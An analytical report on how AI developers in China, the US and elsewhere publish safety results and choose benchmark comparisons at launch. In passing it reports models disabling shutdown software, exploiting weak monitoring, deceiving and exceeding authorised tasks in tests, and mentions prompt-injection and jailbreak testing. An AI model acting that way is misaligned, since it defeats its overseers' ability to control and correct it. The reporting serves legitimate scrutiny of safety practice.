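Outsiders can check many capability scores by running the benchmark again, as Epoch AI did with GPQA-Diamond, but safety tests are often harder to repeat. To measure what a model could do if misused, leading developers test an unreleased "helpful-only" version trained to answer every request. Some tests also need experts in biology or hacking, or access to the model before launch. Outsiders can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but for closed models they depend heavily on what the developer discloses. Audits of safety reporting therefore mostly record whether a developer reported a result, without checking that it is correct.

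### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, and the two middle rows of this table come from subtracting those figures.

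| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result for the specific model, apparently later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases with results at launch may matter most, because customers and journalists form their opinion of a model in its first days. About 70% of the 31 releases that ever had a matching result seem to have got it too late to influence those opinions.

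The count covers only published results, and companies may have tested many of the other models privately. It also gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship. A developer that launches ten versions of a model and publishes a full safety report on only the largest scores 10%. If each of the nine companies had ten major releases in the period, and all 31 results were for those 90 models, coverage of major releases would be 34%, far above 3.6%. About two thirds of the major releases would still lack a published result.

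Nobody appears to have done the same count for American developers. Google and Meta have also released families of small open-weight models, so the same method might produce a low figure for them too. A fair comparison would match major models from both countries by release date and openness, then record which safety results were public on launch day. Without that comparison, the 3.6% shows that Chinese developers publish few safety results, but not that they publish fewer than American developers would if counted the same way.

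### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to an international comparison. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0, and each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

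The most relevant area is risk assessment, which covers the tests companies ran on their current flagship models, how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders took part.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Published safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
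| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D− | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No | No |

With Google DeepMind counted as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. But Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, nearly twice the gap between the two countries. For a buyer, the company that built a model is a much better guide to overall safety practice than its country of origin.

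Grades for risk assessment differ more clearly by country, with every American company graded above every Chinese one. The reviewers found that the weakest companies offered little of substance to assess. However, Mistral also got an F, and it is neither Chinese nor in a country with weak AI rules. Like the Chinese companies, it releases open-weight models and has fewer resources than Google or OpenAI, so a lack of published tests may have more to do with business model and money than with nationality.

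In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argues that the index's method penalises open-weight developers, because the businesses that use their models can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on safeguards that its customers are supposed to supply, but a much weaker reason for publishing no tests of dangerous abilities. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, and its customers need to know what they have to guard against.

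Some companies with poor grades may be hiding bad results. DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the others on outside safety benchmarks, which would give them a motive. Alibaba did better on those benchmarks than the reviewers expected, and they credited it with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but it still got an F for risk assessment. If fear of embarrassment were the only reason to withhold results, Alibaba should have published more. It may have seen little customer demand for such tests, or it may not have run them.

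The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because its index relies mainly on public information, and that it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. The five companies that answered its survey could also fill gaps in the public record. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That probably makes all the grades harsher, but it doesn't obviously favour one country.

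Even the leading companies fall well short of a full test. None ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the index. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model and others without it, so testers can measure how much the model helps. Developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, often pay their outside testers. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing was complete only after "some period of broad internal use".

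One reviewer accused companies of marketing their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal. This criticism applies the commercial explanation to safety. A safety report can help sell a model to a cautious bank, but it needs to look better than the reports from the bank's other likely suppliers, most of which may be American.

The grades also did not move together within either country. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, among the American companies, Meta's grade rose, xAI's and OpenAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's fell and Alibaba's did not change. If growing rivalry with China had been the main influence on American companies' safety practices, their grades might have moved together. The fact that they didn't is only a hint that other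 influences mattered more, because the comparison covers just five American companies and two editions.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about building and using their models, also found large differences among American companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 to about 40 in a year. The index covers much more than safety tests, so a company could score well without testing for dangerous abilities.

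Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the same project, describes a disclosure that foreign suspicion may have prompted. DeepSeek said that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model might have learned from those answers indirectly. It denied deliberately including OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, a late stage of training. American accusations of distillation gave DeepSeek an obvious reason to address the subject. But the disclosure was incomplete. Stanford noted that DeepSeek didn't separate the pages it had crawled from existing datasets.

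### Late and missing model cards in the United States

American companies have also released important models without safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported at the time that Google considered the release experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In SemiAnalysis's terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as having a safety result, but not at launch.

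OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model wasn't at the frontier and so didn't need a separate one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on how a company classifies a release. A developer can call a model experimental while millions of people use it, or call it a minor update while advertising large improvements in coding. Neither company cited foreign competition in its explanation. The two were releasing models within weeks of each other at the time, so domestic competition was enough to explain a hurried launch. These cases show that American companies can also delay or omit safety documents, but a few well-known examples aren't enough to calculate an American rate to compare with the 3.6%.

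### Reporting to the government instead of the public

Under China's rules, much safety reporting goes to officials. Since 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. By mid-2025 the registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools, according to an analysis by the consultancy Trivium described in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. The registry shows that a service exists but doesn't let readers compare safety scores.

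*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for these services. It took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute says Chinese companies widely use such standards as a practical guide to compliance and often follow even draft rules to keep regulators' goodwill. American companies more often make voluntary public commitments. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules alongside the evidence on each company.

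Some of the 813 releases without a safety disclosure may well have gone through tests that officials saw, which weakens any claim that Chinese companies don't test. Unpublished tests do little for a foreign user who downloads the weights. The legal duties apply to services offered in China, so a company that only posts a model online may have less to report.

The tests that regulators require may also not cover the risks that worry researchers most. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese professor who heads a university institute on AI governance, says that China's rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang says regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". A company could therefore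 meet its legal duties without rigorously testing whether its model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### CAICT's anonymous results

Since April 2024, CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, has run its own safety tests with an industry alliance that helps it recruit developers. For the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text, using methods such as prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in the material a model reads. It published the results without attributing scores to companies.

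In July 2025 CAICT, a body affiliated with the Chinese government, rated 15 models in tests of the safety and security of coding models. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It thus publicly reported serious problems in some of China's best-known models.

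Most results in CAICT's November 2025 research report are anonymous, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. The report describes one Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attacks meant to induce such output. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without the model's name. The report does name DeepSeek's R1. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

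Anonymity may make companies more willing to submit models, because customers can't link a bad result to them. The institute can still warn companies privately and publish common weaknesses. But buyers can't use the results to choose a safer model, and companies get no public credit for improving. If two of 15 models are high-risk and nobody knows which, buyers may distrust all 15 a little, which favors the worst companies over the best.

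CAICT's need to keep companies involved explains why it withholds names at least as well as a wish to protect China's image does. It depends on companies that compete with one another in China, and each would dislike seeing a domestic rival advertise a better score. CAICT was also already withholding names in its results for late 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models a major subject of American politics in January 2025. Anonymity would still help protect China's image, because a foreign official can quote a named failure much more easily than an anonymous one.

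For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. The planned tests covered subjects from smartphone AI to automated security testing of agents. A company that expects to fail can choose not to register, and a certificate may show only that a model passed. In disclosure theory, this kind of voluntary certification is better than no disclosure but weaker than a compulsory test.

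Other Chinese safety benchmarks received few updates after their launch. When Ding checked in 2025, SuperCLUE had not added models to its September 2023 safety benchmark since January 2024, though it updated its other benchmarks at least weekly. The project page for Flames, a test of models' values by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had no updates after December 2023. Capability rankings evidently attracted more sustained effort. Ding at first thought that CAICT's tests were shrinking too, but had missed the tests of coding models and later corrected the mistake.

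Some critical results are published with the developer's name. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported on tests of DeepSeek's latest model that a Chinese AI-safety group published in October 2026. The model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still turn off shutdown software, take advantage of weak monitoring and obey deceptive instructions in long tasks. The publication of these results suggests that China has no general rule against embarrassing a national champion.

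### A state benchmark for safety

In July 2026, a research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a new safety benchmark. According to the project notice, which Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, existing frameworks can't meet complex safety needs and industry requires a standard testing platform. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human oversight.

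The new test has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard for generative AI services. That standard's list begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The new test may therefore check mainly whether a model produces forbidden, false or private content. None of the six dimensions is explicitly about dangerous abilities, although the tests will include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

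The centre invited companies to help build the benchmark. They know how their models fail and have expertise that a ministry lacks. They also benefit from questions their models answer well, and Esposito and Zhang's theory predicts that the pressure to favour such questions will grow as the scores become more important. A benchmark that officials use to approve products would carry higher stakes than one researchers use to find faults.

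Chen says the project comes as American and European regulators are also strengthening their oversight of AI. This somewhat supports the view that security concerns in one country encourage more testing in others. Whether they encourage more reporting depends on whether the centre publishes results under companies' names, and it has not yet said publicly if it will.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

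A safety framework is a company's published plan for how it will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only the five American ones had published such a plan by June 2026. The index found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, but that four of the companies had weakened their promises to pause.

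According to the reviewers, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers also say that Google DeepMind in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta retreated from its own. One reviewer objected that under such terms, strict application is "not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and the institute warns of a race to the bottom.

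When OpenAI announced a new version of its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Under this wording, both Anthropic and DeepSeek count as competitors. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

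Foreign companies can affect whether a clause is triggered even if the clause doesn't mention nationality. Suppose that each of OpenAI's eight rivals in the index has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, and that these events are independent. If only the four American rivals counted, the chance that at least one would trigger the clause would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Including the four foreign rivals raises it to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. This increase doesn't depend on patriotic motives, because the least careful company, wherever it is based, can lower the standard that the others have promised to meet.

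China appears by name in the companies' more recent statements about a general pause. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that this would happen only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. International rivalry therefore affects what these companies say they would do about danger. The condition is defensible because if only the most careful company paused, a less careful one might take the lead. Critics can reply that no company will stop if each waits for the others.

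These conditions concern safeguards and pauses, not tests. A company could lower a safeguard because a rival had done so and still run and publish every safety evaluation. It might need the results to show that the change was acceptable. The conditions are good evidence that competition can weaken precautions, but only indirect evidence that it distorts reporting.

Comparing countries by these retreats would also be unfair to American companies, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework to weaken. Publishing a detailed plan exposes a company to criticism it would otherwise avoid, and if the press treats every revision as a scandal, other companies may decide not to publish one.

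### Models that companies and governments held back

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a developer putting safety test results ahead of competition. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 and cited a Wall Street Journal account that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

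OpenAI held its model back and confirmed an unflattering reason for doing so, even though DeepSeek had released a new model that same month and the gap between the countries had narrowed on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure. This is evidence against the idea that national rivalry simply leads companies to ignore bad safety results. However, OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a disaster after release would have cost far more than a delay. This is also only one decision that became public, and there is no record of how many models companies released after similar doubts.

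Governments can also restrict a model over security concerns. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, with safeguards, after its Mythos system had shown an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Such orders may encourage more careful testing, but they could also discourage developers from publishing high hacking scores. Developers may now want to persuade officials that a model is harmless while still impressing customers with its abilities.

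In August 2026, Z.ai compared its new GLM-5.3 model with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence and delayed the open release of the weights, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) includes a statement from a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. It also describes the protections Z.ai added: systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

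Delaying the release was a real precaution, but it was also good publicity because it suggested that the model was powerful enough to be dangerous. Z.ai chose an American model for comparison, which suited both its search for customers and China's effort to catch up.

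## What release documents choose to show

At launch, every developer chooses which rival models to compare with its own and on which tests, as Z.ai did when it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. Seven releases between August 2025 and November 2026 show the range of these choices. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese models with open weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are closed American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model that the company promoted partly on its American origin, and K2 Think comes from the United Arab Emirates. These are prominent releases, not a random sample, so they can show how developers frame results but not how common a practice is or what caused it.

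| Release | Capability results | Safety results | Rivals compared | Obvious rivals missing | Test settings | Appeal to country or openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | No section | 3 American, 2 Chinese | Claude Opus 4.7 | Special maths prompt for V4 Pro | Best open model; Chinese text adds a domestic lead |
| GLM-5.2 | 19 | None | 3 American, 3 Chinese | Claude Fable 5, Kimi K2.6 | Vary by test; outsiders ran three | "No regional limits" |
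| Kimi K3 | 45 | None | 4 American, 1 Chinese | Google's and DeepSeek's models | Vary by model, with footnotes | "Open Frontier Weights" |
| gpt-oss-120b | About a dozen | Yes | OpenAI's own models | All Chinese models | One tester throughout | "Democratic AI rails" |
| K2 Think | 8 | Yes | American and Chinese | Newer Qwen3 versions | Extra help for K2 Think only | An Emirati achievement |

Anthropic and OpenAI split the same kind of material between an announcement and a long system card, so a count from one document is less informative for their closed models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 with a table of 14 benchmarks (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026), and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on safety and alignment. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, with separate sections on biological and chemical dangers,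 hacking, and AI that could speed up AI research.

### How often the Chinese models win their own tables

American models have the best score in 64 of the 86 rows in the three Chinese developers' tables. DeepSeek V4 Pro is first in 3 of the 22 rows in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. GLM-5.2 is first in 2 of 19 rows in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, and Kimi K3 is first in 14 of 45 in Moonshot's card, *Kimi K3*. A developer that chose its tests to prove its country's superiority would presumably have published a table that it wins.

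These tables could still be selective, because developers may have left out tests on which their models did even worse. Including a few losses also makes a table more believable. But the choice of competitors doesn't fit the prediction that national rivalry leads developers to pick foreign models they can beat. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were the strongest American models at the time and beat it on many tests.

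GLM-5.2 does much better against other Chinese companies' models, beating all of them in 11 of the 16 rows where at least one has a score. Z.ai built its headline claim on that kind of comparison. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the summary on Z.ai's code page, calls GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and says it closes much of the gap to the leading closed models. Someone who wants to download a model is mostly choosing among Chinese ones, so a commercial developer would want to make this claim.

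Six of Kimi K3's 14 wins are by half a point or less, including a 0.4-point lead over GPT-5.5 on MMVU, a test of video understanding. In four of the wins, one of the two strongest American models has no score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 against 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot says in a footnote that Kimi K3 compressed its earlier notes whenever they grew too long, and that without this compression it tied GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4. Journalists who copy the table will probably leave out the footnote.

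DeepSeek also ran tests aimed at its home market. On 30 professional tasks in Chinese, V4 Pro had a "non-loss rate" of 63% against Claude Opus 4.6, which counts ties as successes. In everyday Chinese writing, V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.7% of comparisons and lost 34.1%. DeepSeek also reported that the older Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4 Pro on the hardest writing prompts, 52.0% to 45.9%. The report says DeepSeek tested in Chinese because Chinese writing is one of the main things people use DeepSeek for, so the tests are not necessarily national framing.

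### Leaving out the newest rival

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 eight days earlier. Handy AI's newsletter review, *Model Drop*, compared V4 with Opus 4.7 using Anthropic's published scores.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, in DeepSeek's table | Claude Opus 4.7, added by Handy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
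| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 80.6 | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 55.4 | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 69.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 94.2 |

V4 Pro looks about equal to the older model on software repair but is seven to nine points behind the newer one. Handy AI argues that DeepSeek had a full week to update its table and chose not to. A week is short for rerunning 22 tests on a new model, and Anthropic may have used different settings, but DeepSeek could have quoted the published scores with a note. Handy AI is more forgiving about GPT-5.5, which came out at almost the same time as V4.

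The omission made an American lead look smaller and a competitor's product look weaker, so either national rivalry or commercial competition could explain it. DeepSeek's wording doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because it varied between documents. In the technical report, DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro trails the best models by about three to six months in reasoning. Its launch announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) describes performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models" and mentions no lag. A company seeking patriotic credit or sales would have little reason to volunteer the report's estimate. The estimated lag is shorter than CAISI's eight months, but DeepSeek still admitted to being behind, and Khanna later gave the same range in a letter to Lutnick.

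Z.ai left Claude Fable 5 out of its June table, which is understandable because Anthropic had launched the model only about a week before the table's latest scores and the Commerce Department suspended it within days. It is harder to explain why Z.ai included no Kimi model, since Kimi K2.6 was a direct Chinese competitor and was already in DeepSeek's April table. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 but not with any DeepSeek model. If these developers were mainly defending China's standing, they would have no obvious reason to leave each other out.

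OpenAI mainly compared GPT-6.2 Astra with a domestic rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first overall on the same day and Astra second, ahead of models from Google and other Anthropic models. OpenAI had therefore led with a test on which Astra beat the top-ranked model.

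Whether OpenAI should have included Chinese models depends on whether they were close substitutes. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta appeared on Artificial Analysis's chart of the best scores available at each cost. A customer comparing score and price would have looked at American models first, and the selection that mattered at this launch was between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The same two models in different tables

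Z.ai and Moonshot both compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8, about a month apart. Neither model had changed, but the results had.

| Test | Z.ai's table: GLM-5.2 / Opus 4.8 | Moonshot's table: GLM-5.2 / Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.2 / 93.6 | 91.2 / 91.0 |
| FrontierSWE (long software projects) | 74.4 / 75.1 | 67.3 / 66.7 |
| PostTrainBench (improving an AI model) | 34.3 / 37.2 | 34.3 / 34.1 |
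| SWE-Marathon (very long software projects) | 13.0 / 26.0 | 13.0 / 40.0 |
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 76.8 / 77.8 | 82.6 / 83.6 |

On the first three tests, the American model is ahead in Z.ai's table and the Chinese model is ahead in Moonshot's. Z.ai therefore published a less favorable comparison for its own model than its competitor did. The differences are small enough to call these tests a draw in either table, but a newspaper that counts wins would get a different tally for each country depending on which table it used.

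The reasons differ by test. Moonshot recalculated the FrontierSWE "dominance" scores in July, and both models' scores fell by seven or eight points. This would be expected if the score depends on which other models are in the comparison and stronger ones had since been added. On MCP-Atlas, Moonshot used a newer AI model as the judge, and both scores rose by 5.8 points. The gap between them stayed the same, as Esposito and Zhang's formula predicts when both scores share the same bias.

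The worst case is SWE-Marathon, where Moonshot ran Opus 4.8 on a version of the test with speed thresholds adjusted for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. Moonshot copied GLM-5.2's score of 13.0 from Z.ai's release, for which an outside firm had run the test. Its table therefore compares scores from different versions and doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do on the adjusted one. This may have put GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, at a disadvantage. Moonshot also ran PostTrainBench on H20 chips, although the official test uses the more powerful H100.

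National rivalry can affect test results even when a company has no patriotic motive. Export controls affect which chips a Chinese company has, and those chips affect how it runs the test.

A harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, can also change a score. On several coding tests, Moonshot used its own harness for Kimi K3 and ran other companies' models with those companies' harnesses. The footnotes suggest that Moonshot's own harness gave Kimi K3 little if any advantage. On DeepSWE, a software test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with the standard one. On Moonshot's private coding test, it scored 72.9 with Moonshot's harness and 73.7 with Anthropic's, and Moonshot put the lower figure in the table.

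Z.ai reports results on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two rows, one for a standard harness and one labeled "Best Reported Harness". In the second row, its model GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by 82.7 to 78.9. But Opus 4.8 scores 85.0 in the standard row, so 78.9 can't be its best. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also score lower in the "best" row than in the standard one. Z.ai may have meant the best score that each developer had reported, in which case the label is confusing rather than wrong. Its written summary uses the less flattering standard scores, 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 85.0 for Opus 4.8.

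DeepSeek gave its own model a clearer advantage. Its report lists a general instruction for maths problems, which tells the model to reason step by step. DeepSeek gave V4 Pro, at its highest effort, a longer instruction to prove its answer rigorously. DeepSeek says this was meant to draw out deeper reasoning, but doesn't report how much the longer instruction added to the score.

### Safeguards that lower a score

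The two countries' documents differ most clearly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic devote whole sections to it, while the model cards for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no safety results. DeepSeek published a separate document that it called a model card. It covers architecture, licences, intended uses and training data, but gives no test results (DeepSeek, 2026), which Mitchell and colleagues' original proposal for model cards would have required. The headings closely follow the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek probably wrote it for European rules.

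Safety appears in one place in Moonshot's card, as a handicap for the American models. Moonshot's private coding test includes some cybersecurity tasks. Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed 13 of the 80 tasks to a weaker model and refused one more. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards caught ten, and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot disclosed these numbers so that readers could allow for them, which was fair to its rivals. It gave no matching figure for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

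A safeguard that works as intended can count against a model on a capability leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 scored 35.0 on SWE-Marathon against 42.0 for Kimi K3, after its safeguards sent 35% of the tasks to a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, 40% of its tasks were marked as similarly affected. A developer that cares about its rank has a reason to loosen such safeguards or run the benchmark without them. The incentive is the same whoever the rival is. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, it too noted that Fable's results on Agents' Last Exam excluded nine tasks sent to another model.

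OpenAI has also used safety results as a selling point. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Alongside the benchmark scores, it reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Companies rarely advertise how badly their previous product behaved, but this result was easy to publish because customers were about to replace the old model and OpenAI had built the test itself.

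OpenAI's launch charts for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 compared the model's abilities only with those of its own earlier models, such as o3 and o4-mini. They left out Chinese open models, the most likely alternatives for anyone wanting to download a model. In its safety material, OpenAI did test models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba on biology, and it argued that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little danger because existing open models already came close to matching it. Strong Chinese models supported that argument but would have made gpt-oss-120b look less impressive in the launch charts.

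### The dispute over K2 Think

Outsiders challenged K2 Think's score more directly than any other nationally promoted score. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 released the model in September 2025. They announced that, with 32 billion parameters, it matched or beat reasoning models 20 times larger, including DeepSeek V3.1, and they presented it as evidence of the Emirates' place among AI powers. They had built it by further training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

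Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published a rebuttal, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. The lab helps run MathArena, a site that tests models on new maths competitions.

The most serious problem was contamination, meaning that test questions had been in the training data. K2 Think's developers measured its maths ability on 173 hard problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and on three competitions of 30 problems each. The Zurich researchers found at least 87 of the 173 in the model's training data. The headline maths score weighted every problem equally, so Omni-MATH accounted for 66% of the score, and the problems known to be contaminated accounted for a third.

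They found a similar overlap in programming. The makers of one training set had removed problems from October 2024 onwards to keep them for testing. K2 Think's developers tested the model on problems from July 2024 onwards, so about 22% of the test problems were in the training data.

The researchers also objected that the comparison was unequal. K2 Think produced three answers to each problem, and another AI model, which the developers didn't identify, chose the best. That outside model also wrote a plan before K2 Think began. The rivals got one attempt and no plan. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of three independent attempts is right is

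1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

If a model scores 60% with one attempt per problem, letting a perfect judge choose the best of three independent attempts would raise its score to about 94% without improving the model. The actual gain is smaller because real judges make mistakes and attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. Any rival model could also have been tested this way.

The Zurich researchers added that the developers had run OpenAI's open models at medium reasoning effort, although high effort is normal for hard maths, and had used older versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. When the researchers tested K2 Think without outside help, it did worse than an Nvidia model of the same size that was also built from Qwen2.5.

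The developers' technical report addresses part of this by describing K2 Think as a reasoning system whose components include planning and choosing between answers. A customer who uses the whole system benefits from all of them, so testing it as a whole is legitimate. Crediting the result to a 32-billion-parameter model is less legitimate, since the unnamed helper could be any size. The description also doesn't address the objection about contamination.

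The critics could find the overlap only because K2 Think's training data was public. They could not have checked most competing models this way, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. The developers' report also gave safety results, including a fairly weak one for cybersecurity and data protection. K2 Think compares well on disclosure with several more famous models, but that openness made an embarrassing rebuttal possible. In January 2026 the university released K2 Think V2, built on its own base model instead of Alibaba's Qwen, and called it fully sovereign. The change dealt with the awkward question of the first model's nationality, but replacing Qwen does not prevent test contamination.

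### What developers tell customers and governments

Most of these product documents barely mention countries. DeepSeek's English announcement ranks V4 Pro among open models and against closed ones, and ends with the company's commitment to its long-term goal of artificial general intelligence. The Chinese announcement apparently went a little further. *DeepSeek-V4 Preview*, an unofficial English version, says the model leads "both domestically and in the open-source field". The domestic claim compares DeepSeek with other Chinese companies rather than China with other countries.

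Z.ai advertises GLM-5.2's licence as having "no regional limits, technical access without borders". This describes the licence accurately, but foreign customers may well also have read it as a dig at American restrictions, since GLM-5.2 came out in the same month that the US government used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5. Moonshot promises to make "frontier intelligence openly available" and names no country either. Both companies use openness as a selling point where they might have used nationality, and it appeals to foreign buyers whom national branding might put off.

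OpenAI was more explicit in its announcement of gpt-oss-120b, which argued that wide access to open models "created in the US helps expand democratic AI rails". The announcement made this political argument for using the product but left out the competing Chinese products.

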